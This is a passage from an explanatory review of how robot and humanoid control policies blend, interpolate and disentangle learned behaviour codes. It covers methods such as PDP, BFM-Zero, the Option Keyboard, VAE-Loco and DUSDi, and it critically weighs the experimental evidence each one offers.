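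### Fitting a code to a new demonstration

Zhang and colleagues tested PDP on eight simulated tasks, each with several strategies in the training data, such as eight routes around an obstacle for the drawer and four places to grasp the rim of the cup. They then changed each scene in three ways. Two of the changes left exactly one trained strategy that worked, and the third left none.

The robot received one successful demonstration in each changed scene. PDP kept its networks fixed, encoded the demonstration, and then adjusted the code until the denoiser fit the demonstrated actions as closely as possible. The standard diffusion policy instead searched for suitable starting noise. VQ-BeT, a policy that represents actions with a finite set of learned codes, used points along the demonstration as goals.

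| Method | Average success, four main tasks | Average success, all eight tasks |
|---|---|---|
| PDP | 92.0% | 95.0% |
| VQ-BeT | 64.6% | 43.1% |
| Standard diffusion policy | 21.5% | 19.8% |

On a physical robot arm, PDP opened a drawer in all five trials in each of the three changed scenes. The standard diffusion policy opened it in three, one and two of the five trials.

The averages hide large differences between tasks. VQ-BeT almost always failed to take meat off a grill, and this one task accounts for most of its deficit in the first column. On the other three tasks, VQ-BeT averages about 85% and PDP about 93%. In the scene where no trained strategy works, VQ-BeT and another method, BESO, closed the drawer every time, which contradicts Zhang and colleagues' claim that every method except PDP fails there. VQ-BeT also placed a block in 76.0% of attempts and lifted the cup in 70.0%, against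 86.7% and 82.5% for PDP. PDP's main advantage is that it did well on every task, while each of the other methods failed badly on at least one.

To find out whether the arrangement of the codes mattered, Zhang and colleagues removed the geometry loss and repeated two tasks in the scenes where no trained strategy worked:

| Task | With alignment | Without alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Closing the drawer | 100% | 11.7% |
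| Lifting the cup | 82.5% | 62.5% |

This is good evidence that alignment helps, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. The 11.7% is an average of three training runs with a standard deviation of 20.2 points, which is only possible if one run succeeded about 35% of the time and the other two never did. Even the best unaligned run was far behind the aligned space, though its layout was evidently much more usable than those of the other two. On the cup task, the unaligned space still succeeded more than half the time.

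Most of the success on the drawer task came from the encoder, whose first guess at a code gave 98.3% success before any adjustment. With a random code as the starting point, success was only 2.5% after 100 steps of adjustment. On the cup task, adjustment raised success from 61.7% to 82.5% when it started from the encoder's guess, and from 3.3% to 53.3% when it started from a random code. So even in an aligned space, the right code can be hard to find without a demonstration to guide the search, and there is none when someone turns a dial towards a behaviour that nobody has demonstrated.

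### Evidence about the blends themselves

The success rates show that PDP's space often contains a code for a movement just demonstrated to the robot. They don't show what a code halfway between two trained ones does, because the fitted code need not lie between them and the test didn't require predicting the behaviour from λ. The evidence on interpolation is mainly pictures.

For the drawer, Zhang and colleagues moved the code along straight and curved paths between clusters and plotted the gripper's route at each setting. The routes changed gradually from one approach to another, and Zhang and colleagues describe them as collision-free. They made similar plots for the physical arm and report on their project page that the blended movements stayed stable on it, but they give no success rate for these movements.

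The route changes steadily in these plots, which is encouraging for the first of the four tests. The geometry loss gives some reason to hope for the second, but nobody measured whether equal steps in λ produced equal changes in the route. The plots of gripper position aren't enough to judge the third, because they leave out other aspects of the behaviour, such as speed. On the fourth, the drawer blends look competent, but a success rate at each setting would be much stronger evidence.

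The cup is a harder case because the task accepts grasps at only four points on the rim, 90 degrees apart. As the code moved between clusters, the grasp point slid smoothly around the rim. A blend that grasps halfway between two accepted points fails, even though that is exactly what a smooth space should produce.

Zhang and colleagues also argue from theory that if code distance is proportional to trajectory distance, a code midway between two clusters should correspond to a movement intermediate between theirs. That would follow if this proportionality also held for blends, but the loss enforces it only between demonstrations. Even if it did, several movements can be equally far from both endpoints, as east and west were for the ant that could head north or south.

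### Arranging policies by their returns

Dynamic time warping is designed to ignore speed, which is useful when a demonstrator's hesitations don't matter but would make it a poor choice for the walking and sprinting figure. If the trace recorded only the figure's position along a track, a walk and a sprint over the same 50 metres would be almost identical. The geometry loss would pull their codes together and leave hardly any room between them for a jog. Including the limbs in the trace would separate the gaits, but by stride shape, not speed.

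Li, Rozada and Ribeiro (2026), in *Learning Policy Representations for Steerable Behavior Synthesis*, arrange policies by their returns, the total reward each one collects. Their encoder takes a sample of 32 states and the actions taken in them, and outputs a code of 32 numbers. Training ranks policies by how similar their returns are and pushes the distances between their codes towards the same order. If three policies have forward returns of 6,000, 5,800 and 3,000, the first policy's code should be closer to the second's than to the third's. Unlike Zhang and colleagues' loss, theirs controls only the order of the distances, not their proportions.

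Li and colleagues tested the space with HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. One reward measures forward speed and another penalises energy use. In one example, they started from a fast, wasteful policy with a forward return of about 8,000 and an energy return of about −4,000. They then searched for a code with a forward return of 6,000 and an energy return no lower than −3,000.

Across 100 such searches with different targets, 98% ended at a code that met the request, compared with 11% in the space of a standard variational autoencoder, which has no ranking by return. However, these percentages are based on returns predicted by a network. When Li and colleagues ran the resulting policies, the forward return missed its target by 11.67% on average, compared with 40.8% for the standard autoencoder. The behaviour was much easier to control, but a user who asked for a forward return of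 6,000 should still expect to miss by about 700.

They also found that an unrestricted search could reach regions where the predicted returns no longer matched the real ones and the policy stopped behaving coherently. To prevent this, they restricted each step to directions in which the nearby training codes vary. A straight line between two codes isn't restricted in this way, so a space arranged by returns still needs adequate training coverage.

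A return-based distance suits the dial between walking and sprinting, since forward speed is one of the rewards. But it leaves out how the runner moves, so a bounding gait and a shuffling gait with the same speed and energy use rank equally. Their codes can still differ, because the policy has to reproduce each gait, but the ranking doesn't determine which gait a blend should use.

### Describing the difference in words

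Rho, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Language Guided Skill Discovery*, let a user decide in words which differences count. A language model describes each state of the robot and its surroundings, following the user's prompt. Another network turns each description into a list of numbers, and the distance between two states is

d = 1 − cos(angle between the two lists)

Two states with the same description have a distance of 0, so any difference that the prompt leaves out doesn't count towards the distance. In one experiment, the prompt had the model report only the gap between a robot arm and an object until the arm reached it, and then only how far the object had moved. The resulting skills moved the object 0.5 metres on average, about five times as far as those from the next best method.

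The choice of distance measure affects what a robot learns even without a language model. Rho and colleagues explain that rewarding straight-line distance between states tends to favour easy changes, such as moving the arm without touching the object. Giving more weight to rare changes of state instead pushes the robot towards harder behaviours. Researchers choose the formula in both cases, but they have less control over which changes it will favour.

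Language distance can also make a detour shorter than the direct route, which is impossible between ordinary points in space. Suppose three descriptions give lists that point at 0, 45 and 90 degrees. Each neighbouring pair is 0.293 apart, so the route through the middle description is 0.586 long, while the direct distance is 1. No arrangement of codes can match these distances. Dynamic time warping can have the same problem. Rho and colleagues avoid it by comparing only states that are one time step apart, and by using the language distance as an upper limit on how far apart their codes can be. With only an upper limit, two states with very different descriptions could still have similar codes.

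They used this distance to discover varied skills but didn't test blends between them. The distance also compares individual states rather than whole movements, which they suggest changing in future work. A careful route and a reckless one to the same place can end in states with identical descriptions.

### Similar movements with different consequences

In PDP, the distance between behaviours ignores whatever the researchers leave out of the trace. Suppose a robot carries a full cup of water across a table, once with the cup upright and once with it tipped over. If the trace contains only the gripper's position, dynamic time warping treats these as the same movement. Adding the gripper's tilt to the trace would separate them, but someone would have to decide how many degrees of tilt count as much as a centimetre of travel.

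Even a sensible exchange rate wouldn't fully solve the problem, because water spills at a threshold. Tilts just below and just above that threshold are close in shape, so their codes should be close too, and a small error in setting the dial could cause a spill. Penalising spills in the return would push the codes apart, but the designer would have to think of spills before training.

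## What does a blend mean when the code stands for a goal?

A penalty for spills describes an outcome to avoid, whatever the movement looks like. In some policies, the whole code similarly stands for a goal, and the policy has learned movements that achieve it. Averaging two such codes gives an average of their goals, and the best way to pursue that average may be very different from an average of the two movements.

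### From rewards to codes

Reinforcement learning expresses a goal as a reward function r(s), which assigns a number to each state s. The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can over time, but each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ. If γ is 0.9, a reward two steps later counts 0.81 times as much as an immediate one. The value of an action, written Q(s, a), is the discounted total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy.

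Successor features are a quick way to calculate this value for many rewards. Suppose two features describe the simulated figure at each step: its speed, and whether its left hand is up (1) or down (0). A policy's successor features are the discounted totals of these two numbers. With γ = 0.9, a constant 1 per step adds up to 10. A walk at 1.5 metres per second with the hand down has successor features (15, 0), and a jog at 3 metres per second with the hand up has (30, 10). If the reward gives weight 1 to speed and 2 to the raised hand, the walk is worth 15 and the jog 30 + 20 = 50. Changing the weights means redoing only that last sum.

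Somebody had to choose speed and hand position as the features. Forward-backward representations learn the features instead. Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, explain how they work. One network, F, summarises where the policy will go from its current state, and another, B, summarises each state as a possible destination. Training adjusts them until

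discounted time spent in state s′ ≈ F(s, a, z) · B(s′) × (how common s′ is in the training data)

The value of an action is the time spent in each future state multiplied by the reward there, added up over all states. F doesn't depend on s′, so it can be taken outside the sum:

Q(s, a) ≈ F(s, a, z) · [average of r(s′)B(s′) over the training data]

The part in brackets depends only on the reward and serves as its code z. To find the code for a new goal, a program draws states from the training data, calculates the reward in each and takes the average. *BFM-Zero* uses 400,000 states for this. The policy needs no further training, because it has already learned to choose actions with a high F(s, a, z) · z for any code.

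### Blending codes blends rewards

Let z₁ and z₂ be the codes for the rewards r₁ and r₂, and let α be the weight on the first. The code for the blended reward αr₁ + (1 − α)r₂ is

average of [αr₁(s) + (1 − α)r₂(s)]B(s) = αz₁ + (1 − α)z₂

which is the linear blend of the two codes. The same result follows from the other direction. In *BFM-Zero*, the policy with code z learns to maximise the reward φ(s) · z, where φ(s) is B(s) after a fixed linear transformation. For a blended code, this reward is

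φ(s) · [αz₁ + (1 − α)z₂] = α φ(s) · z₁ + (1 − α) φ(s) · z₂

When the code stands for a goal, an agent given a blend of two codes pursues a compromise between the two objectives. The blended objective doesn't specify posture, speed or route, so the agent can use any that score well.

Tirinzoni and colleagues point out that multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change which behaviour is best, so every code can be rescaled to a standard length. The linear and spherical midpoints then both stand for an equal mix of the two rewards, and at other points the two methods give only slightly different mixes. For perpendicular codes, the weights a quarter of the way along the arc are 71% and 29%, compared with 75% and 25% on the straight line.

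Rescaling the endpoints before blending them has a larger effect. If z₁ is four times as long as z₂ before rescaling, r₁ gets a quarter as much weight as r₂ at the midpoint of the rescaled codes. A user who sets the dial to 0.5 then gets a 20:80 mix of r₁ and r₂.

### The Option Keyboard

The argument for combining skills through their rewards is older than these models. In *The Option Keyboard*, Barreto, Borsa and colleagues (2021) give the example of an agent that knows two ways to grasp an object. A mixture of the two movements can fail to grasp anything, even though both are meant to grasp it. They propose combining the rewards instead. Adding the reward for walking to the reward for grasping favours doing both at once, while subtracting the grasping reward from the walking reward favours walking without picking anything up. In their analogy, each trained skill is a piano key and each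 weighted combination is a chord.

Their method doesn't need a new policy for each chord:

1. Train one policy for each basic reward.
2. Learn the value of every policy under every basic reward. Two skills need four value functions.
3. For a given set of weights, add up these values to get each policy's value under the blended reward.
4. At every step, take the action with the highest value under any of the policies.

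In theory, the resulting behaviour scores at least as well on the blended reward as any of the original policies, though it may not be the best possible.

Barreto and colleagues tested this with a simulated four-legged robot that had to reach a moving target. They trained it to travel in three directions, 120 degrees apart, by rewarding velocity in each direction. Agents that could combine these skills reached more targets than an agent that could only switch between them. The combinations mattered most for directions far from the trained ones. The method also did better than adding the skills' value functions, another way to combine them without training.

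Blending two velocity rewards can give an intermediate movement. Suppose one reward is eastward velocity, the other is northward velocity, and the robot is equally fast in every direction. An equal blend then makes northeast the best heading. With 75% of the weight on east, the best heading is about 18 degrees north of east. The heading changes gradually with the weight, though not in proportion to it, and a user can calculate it in advance. If the two rewards are instead northward and southward velocity, they cancel at the midpoint, so no heading is better than any other. At every other setting, the best heading is either due north or due south.

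### When the best behaviour jumps

The difference between these two cases comes from the alternatives available to the agent. Suppose it can go to one of three places and stay there, and that travel time is negligible. Place A gives 1 per step under the first reward and 0 under the second, place B gives the reverse, and place C gives 0.6 under both. Under the blended reward, A gives α, B gives 1 − α, and C always gives 0.6. C is best only when α and 1 − α are both below 0.6, so α must be between 0.4 and 0.6.

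| Weight on first reward (α) | A pays | B pays | Best place if C pays 0.6 | Best place if C pays 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.70 | B | B |
| 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.55 | C | B |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.45 | C | A |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.30 | A | A |

As α rises from 0 to 1, the agent first goes to B, then switches to C at α = 0.4 and to A at α = 0.6. Within each range, changing α has no effect. If C has a value of 0.4 under both rewards, the agent never goes there, because the higher of A's and B's values is always at least 0.5. It switches directly from B to A at α = 0.5. These results don't depend on where C is, so C could be exactly halfway between A and B and still never be chosen.

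*Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard* (Alegre, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) discusses the convex coverage set, a set of policies that includes an optimal one for every linear weighting. Going to C belongs to this set when its reward is 0.6, but not when its reward is 0.4. The dial can't select a policy that some other policy outscores at each setting, even if a person would prefer it.

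Spending half the time at A and half at B may be better, because the agent then averages 0.5 under each reward, which beats 0.4. But this is little use to someone who needs both goals met at the same time. A robot that runs with its hand down and then stands still with its hand up hasn't run with its hand up. For walking with a raised hand, Tirinzoni and colleagues wrote a reward that gives credit only when the speed is in a certain range and the wrist is above a certain height. This reward multiplies the two conditions, whereas an average would give half credit for meeting either one. A program can calculate a code for the multiplied reward directly, but blending the codes for the two conditions won't generally produce that code.

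The shape of the rewards also determines whether a dial from walking to sprinting passes through a jog. Suppose the walking reward is 1 for speeds within 0.5 m/s of 1.5 m/s and 0 otherwise, and the sprinting reward does the same around 7.5 m/s. A jog at 4.5 m/s earns nothing under either, so the best behaviour switches from sprinting to walking at α = 0.5. If each reward is instead the negative squared distance from its target speed, the best speed is 1.5α + 7.5(1 − α), which is 4.5 m/s at the midpoint. Both pairs of rewards have the same best speeds at the endpoints, but only the second pair lets α select the speeds in between.

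### Why a small change in reward can change the behaviour completely

In the example with three places, the payoff from the best choice changes gradually even where the choice itself jumps. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) proves general versions of both facts. The paper is about language models, but its mathematics also covers other agents. If no reward changes by more than ε, no optimal value changes by more than ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. *BFM-Zero* uses γ = 0.98, so its optimal values change by at most 50 times the largest change in reward. The best policy also changes continuously if each state has only one best action and this remains true for all nearby rewards.

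The problem arises when two actions tie for the highest value. Xu adds a tiny amount ε to the value of one of them and works backwards to find a reward that would produce the new values. That reward differs from the original by at most ε(1 + γ), but it makes the action with the added value the only best one. An agent that had been choosing the other action must switch, however small ε is.

Such ties may be rare. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders* (2024) gives the example of a reward equal to c times the agent's position on a line. The agent should go right when c is positive and left when c is negative. Changing c from 1 to 2 makes no difference, but changing it from −0.01 to 0.01 reverses the behaviour. A user who tested only a few values of c could easily conclude that small changes never have such a large effect.

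One remedy is entropy regularisation, the kind of bonus for varied actions that the robot arm's policy received. Xu proves that it makes the policy change continuously with the reward, though it reduces performance somewhat. But only the policy's probabilities change continuously. Suppose C has a payoff of 0.4 and the agent picks a place at random, with probability proportional to exp(payoff/0.1). Its chance of going to A rises from 11% at α = 0.4 to 42% at α = 0.5 and 79% at α = 0.6. As with the coin toss between walking and sprinting, only the average over many runs would change smoothly.

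### What real networks do to the jumps

A trained policy only approximates the best behaviour, and similar codes tend to produce similar actions, so the policy may also turn a jump in the best behaviour into a steep but continuous change. This isn't always an improvement, since a policy that should switch from passing a post on the left to passing it on the right could steer into the post instead.

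A limited number of features also blurs the rewards. Chandrasekar and Machado (2026), in *The Laplacian Keyboard*, study features that are smooth patterns over an environment's states, ordered from the most gradual to the most jagged. If only the first k are kept, they prove that

error in the optimal value ≤ (roughness of the reward) / [(1 − γ)√λₖ₊₁]

where λₖ₊₁ measures how jagged the first omitted pattern is. A smooth reward needs few features, but no fixed, incomplete set is enough for every reward. In one example with four rooms and five features, the best policy for the approximated reward never reached the goal. Blurring could make C look better or worse than it is, so it could move a jump as well as soften it.

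Finally, humanoid policies have objectives besides the one the code stands for. FB-CPR, the method of Tirinzoni and colleagues, adds a discriminator that rewards the policy for moving like people in recorded motions. Without the discriminator, the simulated figure learned roughly how to stand up but not how to stay standing, and its average reward was 24, compared with 152 for the full method. The discriminator's reward also depends on the code, and its reward for a blended code need not equal the blend of its rewards for the endpoints. The result for blended rewards therefore covers only part of what the policy optimises.

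The recordings also influence behaviour that the reward doesn't specify. In one case, the figure was rewarded for running fast in any direction. It ran straight ahead, probably because most of the recorded runners did. When several behaviours score equally under a blended reward, the recordings may also determine which one the figure performs.

### Blending goals on simulated and real humanoids

Tirinzoni and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid with 8,902 motion clips, about 29 hours of motion. The code for a clip is the average of B over its frames, and the code for a pose is the value of B for that single state, so clips, poses and rewards share one space. They trained the policy on codes from clips, codes from individual states, and codes drawn uniformly from the whole sphere. Its training therefore included some codes between those of known skills, unlike the training of PADL's policy.

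To test interpolation, they chose pairs of rewards that could be satisfied together, such as running and raising the left hand. They blended each pair's codes linearly, varying α from 0 to 1. They report that the behaviour changed smoothly and that the blends often combined the two tasks, such as running with the left hand up or spinning while moving. Their evidence is a set of videos. They don't give measurements for these blends or say how many pairs they tried or how many blends failed.

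Choosing compatible rewards made the test easier. Running with a raised hand is like a place C that scores almost 1 under both rewards. If it scored 0.95, it would be the best behaviour for every α between 0.05 and 0.95, so a perfect optimiser would barely change its behaviour over most of α's range. The smooth change in the videos could mean that raising the hand slows the agent somewhat, or that the network blurs the transitions. Measuring speed and hand height at each setting would help distinguish these explanations.

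A related test combined moving forward with each of nine arm positions, using a weighted average of the two rewards. The tasks conflict somewhat, because the arm-raising reward also favours standing still. On average, the figure collected 74% as much reward as separate policies trained from scratch for each combination, ranging from 59% to 87% across combinations. About 98% of human evaluators found its movements more natural than those of the separate policies.

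This is good evidence that the humanoid can pursue a compromise between two goals. It is weaker evidence that changing the weighting would gradually shift its behaviour from one goal to the other, because each combination had only one weighting. Total reward also doesn't show how the humanoid divided its effort, since a score of 74% could come from good movement with badly placed arms or from poor movement with well-placed arms.

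*BFM-Zero* applied a version of FB-CPR to the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints. The experimenters used spherical interpolation to find the midpoints between pairs of codes, then ran the policy with those midpoints in simulation and on the robot. They describe the results as meaningful intermediate skills and show them in pictures. They don't report how many pairs they tried or how often the robot fell, and midpoints alone can't reveal whether the behaviour changes suddenly at other points between the two codes.

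If the endpoints are poses, it is slightly surprising that blending them produces an intermediate skill. The code for a pose stands for a reward that, with perfect features, would be given only for that exact pose. The midpoint between two pose codes would then reward either pose and nothing in between, so the robot should adopt one of them. But each code has only 256 numbers, so the reward probably spreads to similar poses, and a pose between the two could get enough reward from both to be the best choice. In that case, the blend looks like a halfway movement because the features are imprecise.

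The robot also followed blended rewards, for example by walking backwards with its arms raised. The evidence for this is again pictures. In simulation, *BFM-Zero* measured performance on 24 rewards, including eight combinations. The average score was 26% lower than that of an idealised version that had full information about the robot's state and was trained without random changes to the physics. For copying recorded motions, the gap was about 2%.

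The endpoints can also vary, because a program calculates each reward's code from a random sample of states, and different samples can give different codes. On the robot, the same arm-raising reward produced several distinct behaviours. In simulation, a few of the codes for standing still performed very poorly. Anyone who wants repeatable blends should calculate both endpoint codes once, check what each does, and then keep them fixed.

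Blending can also work when codes don't stand for rewards. *Behavior Foundation Model for Humanoid Robots* (2025) blended two codes for the same roundhouse kick, one produced by specifying only the movement of the robot's base and the other by specifying only certain points on its body. With the code halfway between them, the robot completed the kick. The argument about blended rewards doesn't apply here, because the result depends on how the network arranged its codes.

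### Changing the weights during a task

A fixed blend commits the agent to one compromise for the whole task. The Option Keyboard can avoid this because a higher-level policy chooses new weights as the situation changes. Alegre and colleagues prove that this lets an agent solve some tasks that no fixed weighting can, provided that the best action in each state is also the best under some weighting. In their test, an agent on a grid had to collect every item of one type before any of the other. It learned to do so, while a standard algorithm that started from scratch failed. But the proof doesn't cover stopping at place C when it yields 0.4, because no weighting makes that the best action.

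In their driving simulation, the agent had to go fast and stay in the right-hand lane. It accelerated while that lane was occupied, moved over after ten steps, and later accelerated again. It met both goals by switching between skills at sensible times and needed no manoeuvre halfway between them. Chandrasekar and Machado likewise solved their four-room example by running three codes in turn for up to six steps each.

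Other recent methods give up simple averaging. *Finer Behavioral Foundation Models via Auto-Regressive Features and Advantage Weighting* (2024) makes the meaning of later parts of the code depend on earlier parts, so that codes can represent rewards more precisely. As a result, a blend of two codes no longer necessarily represents a blend of their rewards. *Action-Aligned Latent Planning for Versatile Humanoid Loco-Manipulation* (2026) trains another network to choose codes that combine an interaction, such as handling an object, with a requested style of movement. One part of the network's reward keeps the interaction valid, and another, based on successor features, keeps the movement close to the requested style.

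Some goals can't be put into the code. *Latent Jacobian Steer* (2026) points out that the B network in a BFM-Zero controller receives only the robot's own joints and body movements. A reward that depends on a door, a cube or a contact force therefore has no exact code. Nor would a penalty for spilling water from a cup, unless the robot's posture revealed the spill.

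## Can one part of a behaviour be adjusted while the rest stays fixed?

Blending two goals or two movements usually changes several aspects of a behaviour at once, but users often want to change only one. For example, a passenger who wants a car to go faster doesn't also want it to turn or switch off its headlights.

Suppose a driving agent has two skills, A and B, which differ in three subskills:

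| | Speed | Steering | Headlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill A | 10 m/s | straight | off |
| Skill B | 20 m/s | 10° left | on |
| Halfway blend of A and B | 15 m/s | 5° left | no halfway setting |
| Skill A with B's speed | 20 m/s | straight | off |

Blending skills A and B with a single parameter, λ, moves all three subskills (speed, direction and headlights) towards B together. Replacing only the speed leaves the rest of skill A unchanged and produces a fast car that goes straight with its headlights off. No setting of λ produces this combination, because it isn't on the path from A to B.

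Adjusting one part of a car's behaviour is easy if the code is disentangled, with one number for speed, one for steering and one for the headlights. In an entangled code, speed might depend on the sum of the first two numbers and steering on their difference, so raising the first number makes the car both speed up and turn. The agent can still produce every combination of speed and steering, but a user who wants only more speed has to know to raise both numbers by the same amount.

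### Learning a code for one trot

In *VAE-Loco*, Mitchell, Merkt and colleagues (2022) looked for a disentangled code in the trot of ANYmal, a four-legged robot. Their training data came from a simulated ANYmal that trotted over flat ground at many speeds and in many directions, but always with the same gait. Each foot swung for 0.5 seconds and rose 10 centimetres, and between swings all four feet stayed on the ground for 75 milliseconds. They aimed to control these three settings separately, although the data contained only one value of each.

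They used a variational autoencoder. Its encoder outputs a bell curve for each number in the code, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and its decoder works from a random draw. Training minimises

loss = reconstruction error + β × KL

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the encoder's bell curves are from a standard one with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For each number in the code, it is

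½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

If a number has μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every movement, this penalty is zero, but the draws are pure noise and give the decoder no information. With μ = 2 and σ = 0.1, the number carries precise information and the penalty is about 3.8. Using a number therefore improves the training objective only if it reduces the reconstruction error by more than β times its penalty. This favours a compact code and encourages the numbers to vary independently, but it doesn't guarantee that each one matches something a person would name. Hu and colleagues cite earlier work showing that this kind of penalty can't ensure disentanglement by itself.

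In VAE-Loco, the encoder compresses the last 0.4 seconds of the robot's motion into a code, and the decoder uses the code to predict the robot's current state and the next 47.5 milliseconds. The desired velocity goes directly to the decoder. A contact predictor network also uses the code to predict which feet are on the ground. Its errors are added to the loss and also train the encoder, which pushes the codes for different stances apart.

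A trot repeats a cycle of four stances: all feet down, one diagonal pair down, all feet down again, and the other diagonal pair down. After training, the codes clustered by stance in the same order as the gait, so looping through the clusters produced a trot. Mitchell and colleagues then varied each number of the code in turn with a sine wave and watched what the decoder produced. Oscillating one number made the robot step, and oscillating another changed the length of its steps.

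To control the gait, they replaced the stepping number with a signal of their own:

z = A sin³(φ)

The phase φ advances at every time step. A larger amplitude A makes the feet rise higher, and a shorter period makes each swing quicker, which raises the cadence, or steps per second. When the signal is at zero, all four feet are on the ground, so holding it at zero keeps them there longer. The controller runs 400 times a second, so a pause of 25 time steps lasts 62.5 milliseconds.

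Most of the codes discussed so far stay constant while a skill runs, but this one has to change. The user sets the signal's amplitude, period and pause, and the signal changes the code. All three settings act through the same number, so the ability to adjust them separately comes partly from the signal's design.

The contact predictor helped align the code with the gait. When Mitchell and colleagues stopped its errors from training the encoder, the boundaries between stances blurred and rotated by about 30 degrees. At that angle, moving the stepping number by 1 moves the code by 0.87 in the intended direction and 0.5 at right angles to it. A user who adjusted the step height would change the step length too. Rotating the signal by 30 degrees would correct this, but someone would have to measure the angle first.

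*Next Steps* (Mitchell, Merkt and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the work, emphasises that disentanglement emerged from training and wasn't built in. The later comparison suggests that the contact labels were partly responsible, at least for the alignment with a single number.

### Changing the trot on two robots

Mitchell and colleagues varied the three settings on a real ANYmal B, which weighs 35 kilograms, as it walked around their laboratory:

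| Setting | In training | On the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Swing time | 500 ms | 125 to 312.5 ms |
| Time with all feet down | 75 ms | about 19 to 325 ms |
| Step height | 10 cm | lowered smoothly to 0 |

They even changed the cadence while a foot was in the air, raising it from four steps a second at take-off to eight at touchdown. They then ran the same network on an ANYmal C, which weighs 50 kilograms and has motors about twice as strong, and could again vary the gait. They didn't retrain the network, but they rescaled its torque readings and gave a separate low-level controller a model of the new robot.

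Every swing on the ANYmal robot was shorter than the only swing time in training, so the gait was well outside the range of the training data, not a blend of two known gaits. By contrast, the simulated walker of Rocca and colleagues fell over when they moved it only slightly past its trained policies. ANYmal may have succeeded because a faster signal sends the code round much the same loop in less time, so most of the codes are familiar even though the gait is new. The low-level controller also kept the joint torques within the robot's limits, although it couldn't make an infeasible plan work.

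The robot did fairly well on the third test, which is whether other aspects of the behaviour stay fixed. The swing time fell from 312.5 to 188 milliseconds while the time with all feet down stayed at 62.5 milliseconds, and the robot kept following separate commands to turn. Mitchell and colleagues don't report whether the step height stayed constant. The fourth test is competence, and a standard measure of balance had a similar distribution on the robot and in the training data.

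Even with the pause set to zero, the stance with all four feet down lasted 19.4 milliseconds on average, because the code has to cross the region for that stance to get from one diagonal pair to the other. A signal that jumped across the region would avoid this, but it would require a sudden acceleration that the low-level controller might not be able to follow.

Changing one gait setting, such as cadence, can also affect the robot's balance even if the other settings stay the same. When someone shoved the robot with a broom, the network's loss jumped because the motion no longer resembled the training data. The planner responded by cutting the swing time from 250 to 125 milliseconds, which let the robot recover from harder shoves than it could at a constant cadence.

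The robot could only trot, and only on flat ground. Mitchell and colleagues say other footfall patterns would need a new network trained on those gaits.

### One component for each factor

With VAE-Loco, researchers had to inspect the code after training to find the number that controlled stepping. DUSDi, a method from Hu and colleagues, instead assigns each part of the code a job before training. It requires the environment's state as a list of factors, such as a car's speed, steering and headlights, and gives the code one component for each factor.

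DUSDi rewards each component for affecting its own factor and penalises it for affecting the others. It measures both effects with mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity tells you about another. In practice, two networks try to guess the component's value zⁱ. One sees only the component's own factor, sⁱ, and the other sees all the remaining factors, s^(¬i). The reward is

r = sum over components of [ log q(zⁱ | sⁱ) − λ log q(zⁱ | s^(¬i)) ]

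where q is the probability that each network gives to the correct value. Here λ is the strength of the penalty, not an interpolation dial, and Hu and colleagues set it to 0.1.

For example, suppose the speed component has five possible values:

| What the speed component changes | Guess from speed | Guess from steering and headlights | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed only | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| Speed and headlights | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.09 |
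| Nothing | 0.2 | 0.2 | −1.45 |

A probability of 0.2 is no better than chance. The agent gains a lot by controlling the speed and a little more by leaving the headlights alone.

Hu and colleagues scored the results from 0 to 1, with a higher score meaning that each component's effects are more concentrated on one factor. They compared DUSDi with a method that used the same divided code but rewarded only skills that were recognisable from the state as a whole.

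| Environment | DUSDi | Same code, no separate rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Shooting game | 0.864 | 0.016 |
| Ten agents with ten stations | 0.705 | 0.002 |
| Simulated household robot | 0.833 | 0.017 |

Dividing the code into components doesn't disentangle the behaviour unless the training objective gives each component a separate role. The comparison method's skills were repeatable and fairly recognisable, but each component affected many factors. The skills scored between 0.75 and 0.82 on a related measure of how well the code predicts the resulting states, compared with 0.85 to 0.90 for DUSDi.

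Disentangled components are useful for learning new tasks. Ten components with five values each give almost 9.8 million combinations. If the components are fully independent, an agent can in principle see what every value does in five trials, by setting all the components to their first value, then all to their second, and so on. Hu and colleagues froze the trained skills and had a higher-level policy choose a new combination every 50 time steps, on 13 tasks in four environments. DUSDi did much better than the entangled skills of Eysenbach and colleagues in the three environments above, where the agent had to control several things at once. It did little better with a simulated walker, whose tasks only involved moving its body from place to place.

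These experiments are better evidence for recombining behaviours than for interpolating between them, because a component with five separate values has no setting between the second and third. Hu and colleagues sketch a version with continuous components but don't test it. Its reward, like that of Eysenbach and colleagues, wouldn't put the speeds in order.

*Focused Skill Discovery* (Colaço Carr, Sun and Allen, 2025) describes a problem with DUSDi's penalty. Suppose one component controls the position of a robot's gripper, and every value of that component makes the arm knock over a cup of coffee. The fallen cup doesn't reveal which value the agent received, so DUSDi applies no penalty. DUSDi encourages side effects to be the same for every value, but it doesn't require them to be absent. This arm would pass the third test, because changing the value makes no difference to the cup, but it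 would fail the fourth, because it spills the coffee at every value.

Their alternative directly penalises any change in the other factors between the start and end of a skill. In a grid world with fragile plants, agents using these skills collected resources without destroying plants, even when the task's reward did not depend on the plants. Agents using DUSDi's skills did destroy plants. But the penalty misses any change that is reversed before the skill ends, such as a car turning its headlights off on a dark road and then back on.

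### Combining components on a real robot

*Divide, Discover, Deploy* (Cathomen, Mittal and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea of separate components to a real four-legged robot, the ANYmal-D. The user divides the robot's state into factors, such as position, turning rate, height and tilt, and chooses a training method for each. Once the robot's controller had been trained in simulation, an operator could adjust the components by hand, making the robot walk with its body pitched or rotate while crouching.

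Some of these components are continuous, and their codes are lists of shares that add up to 1, such as (0.8, 0.2). Early in training, one share is close to 1, which makes the skills easy to tell apart. Once a network can identify the skills reliably, the program gradually spreads the codes out until every mixture is equally likely. The policy therefore trains on the codes in between, which DUSDi's discrete components don't have.

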